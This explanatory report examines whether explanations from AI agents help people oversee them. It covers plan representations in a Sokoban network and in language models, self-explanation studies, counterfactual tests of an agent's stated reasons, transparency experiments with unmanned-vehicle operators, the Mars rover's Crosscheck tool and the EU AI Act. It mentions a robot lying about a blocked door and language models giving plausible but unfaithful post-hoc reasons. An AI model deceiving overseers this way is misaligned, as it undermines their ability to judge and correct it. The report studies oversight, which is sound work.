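Although each step lost the agent 0.1 points in training, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the plan channels represent this penalty. "The agent took this route because extra steps lose points" is therefore an unfaithful explanation, even though it correctly describes the training and predicts most of the agent's choices. The faithful explanation is that this route connected first. The difference can matter in practice, because the researchers used their account of the mechanism to make the agent take the longer of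 two paths. Changing the step penalty after training would have had no effect on the agent, whereas a planner that minimises the total penalty would have responded.

The network's layout made this analysis easier because each square of the board has its own place in every layer. The researchers studied one network in detail and found similar mechanisms in four others.

### Plans inside language models

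A language-model agent reads a description of its situation and writes its next action as text. Its internal numbers, or *activations*, do not correspond to a map in that way.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for plans in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, as it crossed grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. After the model had written out its reasoning, a decoder predicted its next action correctly 66.5 per cent of the time. The decoder predicted all of the first five actions correctly at most 7.3 per cent of the time, which is well above the 0.1 per cent expected from random guessing but far too low for an overseer to rely on.

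The researchers also decoded the model's map of the grid. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map, which suggests explanations such as "the agent turned left because it had misplaced the goal". This figure needs to be compared with chance, because two of the four directions often lead towards the goal on an open grid, so even an unrelated map would make many wrong moves look reasonable. In preliminary tests, changing the activations in a single layer did not change the model's behaviour, so it remains uncertain whether the decoded information affects the model's moves.

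Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that planning requires an internal representation that both causes a later word and shapes the words leading up to it. Being able to predict a model's future output isn't enough, since a program that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 is predictable but doesn't plan. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", for example, a model has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". In the 14-billion-parameter model, the largest of the five Qwen-3 models whose internals they analysed, they found features representing the upcoming word. Switching these features off made a correct "an" less likely, and strengthening them made "an" more likely in cases where the model had failed. However, even large models seldom planned far ahead when completing rhyming couplets.

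Accurate internal information can also go unused. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, tested three language models as agents on partly visible 5 by 5 grids. They trained a probe to rank the four possible moves by the remaining distance to the goal on the map revealed so far. Depending on the model, the probe identified the best move while the agent chose a worse one in 34 to 58 per cent of situations. The agent chose the best move while the probe ranked another first in less than 2 per cent. Explaining the agent's choice by the probe's ranking would have been wrong in every situation in the first group, because the agent had gone against that ranking.

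Part of the gap might come from the probe. The researchers trained it on the correct distances, so it may combine details of the map that the model never combines. But changing the activations showed that the model's choice depends on more than a probe can read. Edits along the probe's direction had limited and inconsistent effects, while edits based on how activations naturally vary with the value of an action worked better, raising the smallest model's success rate from 14 to 30 per cent on 100 test maps.

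These methods require access to the model's activations, and a result for one model may not apply to another. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) suggests that where in a model planning information forms depends on the model's scale and architecture.

### Asking the model to explain itself

Asking a language model why it did something is much easier. If its answer is informative, readers should be better at predicting what the model will do in a related case. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this with yes/no questions, which are simpler than plans.

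In the first phase, the study's 28 participants saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question. If the original question was whether a cheetah could outrun a car, for example, the follow-up might be whether it could outrun a sports car. In the second phase, participants also read GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. The study used 50 original questions, each with seven follow-ups.

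| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

Confidence rose sharply, but accuracy hardly changed. The small gain in accuracy could be due to chance, and some of the extra confidence may have come from practice, since the explanations appeared only in the second phase. An overseer who became this much more confident while still being wrong more than a third of the time would be less able to judge when to check the system.

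Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up question. They could mislead when they contained a persuasive detail that didn't affect the next answer. One participant read that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that it would call police work dangerous.

Hong and Roth conclude that self-explanations help users anticipate a model's behaviour, but their human results support this only weakly. Other language models, acting as judges, improved much more, by about 15 percentage points for the stronger judge and 30 for the weaker one. But in the human study's sample, the judge's predictions matched people's only about 60 per cent of the time, so its improvement is weak evidence of how much an overseer would benefit.

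### The same sentence from two different agents

Suppose two agents fetch coffee from the kitchen, and each explains, "I went to the kitchen because I had a staff card." The first runs a goal-plan tree. Its program checked for a card before choosing the kitchen, and the explanation reports that check. The second is a language model that writes its explanation after acting, in a new computation that may produce a plausible reason without retrieving the one that determined the action. Even if the agent had a card and the kitchen required one, the agent might have gone there without checking.

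Reasoning that the model writes before acting is more likely to be faithful, because the model can use it when choosing the action. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies policies that can decline to act, found that probes could barely predict the decision before the written reasoning but could do so afterwards. This is evidence that the reasoning wasn't just a justification for a decision already made. It isn't conclusive, since the decision might have existed earlier in a form the probes couldn't detect.

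Even if the reasoning as a whole influences the action, a particular sentence in it may not. Hong and Roth cite earlier research in which changing a model's stated rationale did not change its prediction. An overseer therefore does best to treat written reasoning as a testable hypothesis about the decision.

### Testing an explanation by changing the situation

Someone can usually run a trained policy again in a different situation. This makes it possible to test the second coffee agent's explanation:

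1. Take away the staff card and leave everything else the same. If the card was the reason, the agent should go to the kitchen less often.
2. Give back the card and change something the explanation doesn't mention, such as the colour of the door. The agent's choice should stay the same.
3. If the agent wrote its reasoning before acting, remove the statement about the card from that text and let it choose again. This tests whether the statement itself affected the choice.

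Language models can give different answers to the same input, so each version of the input needs several runs. If the agent goes to the kitchen in nine runs out of ten both with and without the card, the explanation that it went because of the card has failed, even if it sounds sensible. Testing in a simulator is safer and cheaper, but the results are only useful if the agent behaves in much the same way outside it.

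An explanation can predict an agent's moves correctly and still be wrong about the mechanism. "This agent minimises the number of steps" would predict the right moves on most Sokoban levels, because the network usually takes the shorter route. A level where the longer path connects first would be more revealing, because "this agent takes whichever path connects first" would predict different moves there.

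## Supervisors of unmanned vehicles: whether explanations improve decisions

An operator defending a base directs unmanned aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommends a plan and a backup, and the operator chooses between them. She may have information that the agent lacks, such as what her commander wants. An explanation could help her notice what the agent has left out, or it could just make her more willing to accept its recommendation.

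Mercado, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested this in a simulation with college students. Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions. In every block, the agent recommended the wrong plan three times because it hadn't taken account of outside information, such as an intelligence report. The display changed from block to block:

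- *Plan only:* the recommended vehicles and their tasks.
- *Plan with reasons:* text and a pie-shaped chart also showed how speed, coverage and other factors affected the recommendation.
- *Reasons with uncertainty:* the display also marked what the agent didn't know, for example how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) gives the rates for the two fuller displays and their gains over the plan alone. The plan-only figures below are those rates minus the gains. The last row combines the results for the five right and three wrong recommendations in each block.

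| | Plan only | Plan with reasons | Reasons with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| All decisions correct | 68% | 80% | 86% |

Participants who saw only the plan did little better than the 62.5 per cent they would have scored by accepting every recommendation. Showing them the reasons for the plan helped them both accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. Showing uncertainty as well significantly improved their rejection of incorrect recommendations but made no significant difference to their acceptance of correct ones. Neither response time nor workload increased with the amount of information.

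Even with the fullest display, participants accepted about one in five wrong recommendations. The task was also easier than much real supervision, because participants only had to choose between two finished plans. The information in the explanations was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. The experiment shows that people can use a faithful explanation to notice what an agent has overlooked, but it doesn't test how they respond to a persuasive false one, such as the robot's lie about a blocked door.

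### Why an experiment needs wrong plans

Suppose a new explanation makes people more willing to accept any recommendation. The share of right recommendations they accept rises from 76 to 90 per cent, but the share of wrong ones they reject falls from 55 to 30 per cent. In an experiment where every recommendation was right, the share of correct decisions would rise by 14 percentage points. With five right recommendations and three wrong ones, it would fall slightly, from 68.1 to 67.5 per cent.

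Unless an experiment includes wrong plans, researchers can't distinguish better judgement from greater willingness to agree. The 2026 trust study with the pancake robot and the drone had no wrong plans, so it couldn't measure oversight. Sukkerd and colleagues' navigation study could, because it included unsuitable routes.

Overall accuracy can also be high despite poor oversight if wrong plans are rare. When a planner produces one wrong plan in every 100, an overseer who approves everything is correct 99 per cent of the time but never catches a wrong plan. Researchers therefore need to report how often people reject wrong plans separately from how often they accept right ones.

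Rare mistakes may also be harder to catch. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes an "automation conundrum" in which the more reliable a system is, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and step in effectively. Participants who encounter three wrong recommendations in eight have much more reason to check each one than someone who has approved 200 good plans in a row, so the 81 per cent rejection rate may not carry over to a reliable planner.

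### When an extra detail removes the benefit

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes two experiments in which participants guided a convoy through a simulated environment. An agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes, some of them wrong. One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw the reason for it, such as dense fog ahead. A third group saw the recommendation, the reason, and the age of the report the reason was based on, such as one hour.

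In the experiment where participants knew little about the alternative route, the group that saw only the reason made the fewest incorrect acceptances and performed best. Adding the report's age removed most of this benefit. The researchers suggest that the age was hard to interpret. An hour after a report of fog, the fog might have cleared or thickened, and nothing in the display helped participants decide which.

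Trust was a poor guide to performance. The group that performed best reported the lowest trust, although Bhaskara describes the trend as slight. The display that showed the report's age had the highest trust rating, but a designer who chose it for that reason would have led users to accept more bad advice.

In the other experiment, where participants had information about both routes, explanations appeared to harm people who described themselves as prone to complacency more than they helped anyone else. Explanations may therefore make some supervisors more careful while leading others to stop checking.

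### Results from other experiments

van de Merwe and colleagues screened 1,575 papers published between 2000 and January 2021 and kept 17 experiments, about half of them on military tasks. Overall, showing people more of an automated system's workings tended to improve their performance and their awareness of the situation without adding to their workload. The researchers draw this conclusion for people who respond to an agent's proposals or supervise it, but not for those who only monitor it. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, later tested such displays for ships that avoid collisions automatically. It also found effects on awareness and performance but none on workload.

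Results vary considerably around the average. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports that when Mercado and colleagues' experiment was replicated, participants again performed best with the most information but took longer to respond. Bhaskara notes that an early account of the replication didn't include enough statistics to tell whether the differences in accuracy were significant.

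The type of uncertainty information an agent gives also matters. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, more detailed explanations helped people accept correct advice and distinguish it from incorrect advice. Telling them whether the system was "somewhat" or "highly" confident did not improve accuracy. This need not contradict Mercado and colleagues, whose display identified particular unknowns. A participant who reads that fog may affect a vehicle's speed knows what to check, but she can't locate the problem from a general confidence level.

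One possible remedy for over-reliance is to give the supervisor only the information behind a recommendation, without the recommendation itself. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues varied the two separately in a task with unmanned vehicles. Participants seemed to examine the information more closely when they had no recommendation, but extra information improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with it. Recommendations also made decisions faster and more accurate, so withholding them would have worsened participants' performance overall.

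### Faster decisions that were no more accurate

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) used a task in which the explanation contained the agent's mistakes. Participants chose between two unmanned vehicles, each scored on how soon it would arrive, how easily others could discover it and how much fuel it would use. Lower scores were better, and each mission gave the three scores different weights. Symbols on a map showed conditions, such as rain, that raised or lowered a score.

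An automated adviser recommended one vehicle. A basic display showed how the adviser weighted the three scores. A detailed display also showed which vehicle the adviser rated better on each score and included a graph of how the adviser calculated the result.

Suppose arrival time matters most and the vehicles are equal on everything else. Lower scores are better. Vehicle 1 scores 20 and vehicle 2 scores 25, but rain on vehicle 1's path adds 10 to its score, which makes vehicle 2 the better choice. If the adviser misses the rain, it recommends vehicle 1, and its graph shows a score of 20 with no rain symbol. A participant can spot the mistake by comparing the graph with the map, but on the graph alone, vehicle 1 clearly looks better.

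The adviser recommended the wrong vehicle on 20 per cent of missions. Sometimes it also made a smaller mistake that didn't affect the recommendation, so participants couldn't simply reject its advice whenever they noticed an error. In the first of the two studies, 73 students each completed 150 missions.

Across both studies, the detailed display made decisions faster but not more accurate. Letting participants choose the display for each mission didn't improve accuracy either. They chose the detailed one for 41 per cent of missions, more often when a mission seemed difficult but not when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus.

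If decisions got faster but no more accurate, some participants may have used the graph as a shortcut instead of checking it, though the overall results can't establish this. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which more detailed explanations made people more inclined to agree with the adviser but no better, and sometimes worse, at rejecting wrong advice. They connect this with *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a system's advice instead of looking for information oneself.

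The basic display already included part of the adviser's reasoning, so the studies compared a small amount of explanation with a larger amount and don't show that explanations are useless. When the researchers combined the data from all their experiments with this task, the detailed display did improve accuracy, reduce decision time and workload, and increase trust.

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports an experiment with this kind of task that omits a basic display because such displays have consistently led to poor outcomes. Such an experiment can show whether extra detail helps, but not how much supervisors gain from having any explanation at all.

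### Why an activity is missing from a Mars rover's day

The team operating NASA's Mars 2020 rover, Perseverance, specifies each day's activities and the constraints on them, and a scheduler called Copilot decides when each activity should happen. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes Crosscheck, a tool that explains Copilot's results to the people who plan the rover's activities.

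The planners mainly want to know why the scheduler left an activity out. They consider every activity they enter mandatory, so they need to know what to change when one is missing. Agrawal and colleagues consider this harder to work out than why an activity is misplaced, because a planner can usually inspect a misplaced activity and identify the constraint that someone forgot to include.

Copilot places activities in order of priority and never moves one it has already placed. This keeps the computation short enough for a version on board the rover, where the available computing power is several thousand times lower than on a typical laptop. The version on Earth uses the same algorithm so the team can predict what the onboard version will do.

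Crosscheck first finds the point at which the missing activity could no longer fit. If the activity is 40th in priority, Crosscheck reruns the scheduler with roughly the first 20 activities and the missing one. If the missing activity fits, a later activity must have caused the problem, so the next run includes about 30. If it doesn't fit, the next run includes about ten. Halving the range each time finds the point in about six runs.

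Crosscheck then searches for the constraints responsible. It computes when the activity could take place under each constraint alone and checks whether these times overlap, first in pairs, then in threes, and so on. Suppose drilling may start only between 9:00 and 11:00 but has to follow a photograph that the rover finishes taking at 12:00. No start time satisfies both constraints. The planner could extend the drilling window or change the constraints on the photograph so that the rover takes it earlier.

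This is a conflict set like the one that kept the inspection crew from visiting both the dam and the tunnel. In realistic plans, these conflicts have involved at most three constraints. The inspection crew's conflict held for every possible plan, whereas Crosscheck's depends on what the scheduler has already placed. A scheduler that could go back and move the photograph might have fitted in both activities. Crosscheck's answer accurately describes what Copilot did, but it doesn't prove that no complete schedule exists.

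Even when the constraints leave a suitable time for an activity, it may drain the battery too far, exceed the rover's power limit or leave the rover too little time to sleep. For energy problems, planners can choose a moment and see how much energy each activity has used by then, listed from largest to smallest. In one example, heating the rover's driving system used about 836 kilojoules and heating its arm used about 583, while the next item used 69. The scheduler adds this heating automatically, so a planner who looked only at the activities she had entered could easily miss the main cause of the shortage.

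The energy list can also mislead her because it includes everything since the start of the plan, even activities that finished before the battery was last full. Those can't have contributed to a later shortage, and Agrawal and colleagues planned to remove them.

Before the landing, planners tested Crosscheck in weekly sessions. They could usually tell what to change from its short notes alone, although some of its scheduling terms were unfamiliar and new users would need training. The mission was using Crosscheck by 2021. This is evidence that working operators found it practical, but Agrawal and colleagues report no controlled test of whether it improved schedules. Crosscheck mainly explains why an activity was not scheduled, so it is less useful to someone deciding whether to approve a complete but poor schedule.

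As the rover takes more decisions itself, the team may also need to know why it departed from the expected schedule. *Simple Planner* (Connell, 2025) describes a system that lets Perseverance adjust to unexpected temperatures or battery performance. Agrawal and colleagues had proposed using Crosscheck to explain such departures too, by analysing records of what happened on board.

### What European law requires

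Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include safety components used in managing electricity supply. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The article doesn't prescribe a type of explanation or set the number of wrong plans an overseer should catch. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it wouldn't cover many of the vehicles these experiments simulate. Most high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, including electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU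 safety laws already regulate (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).
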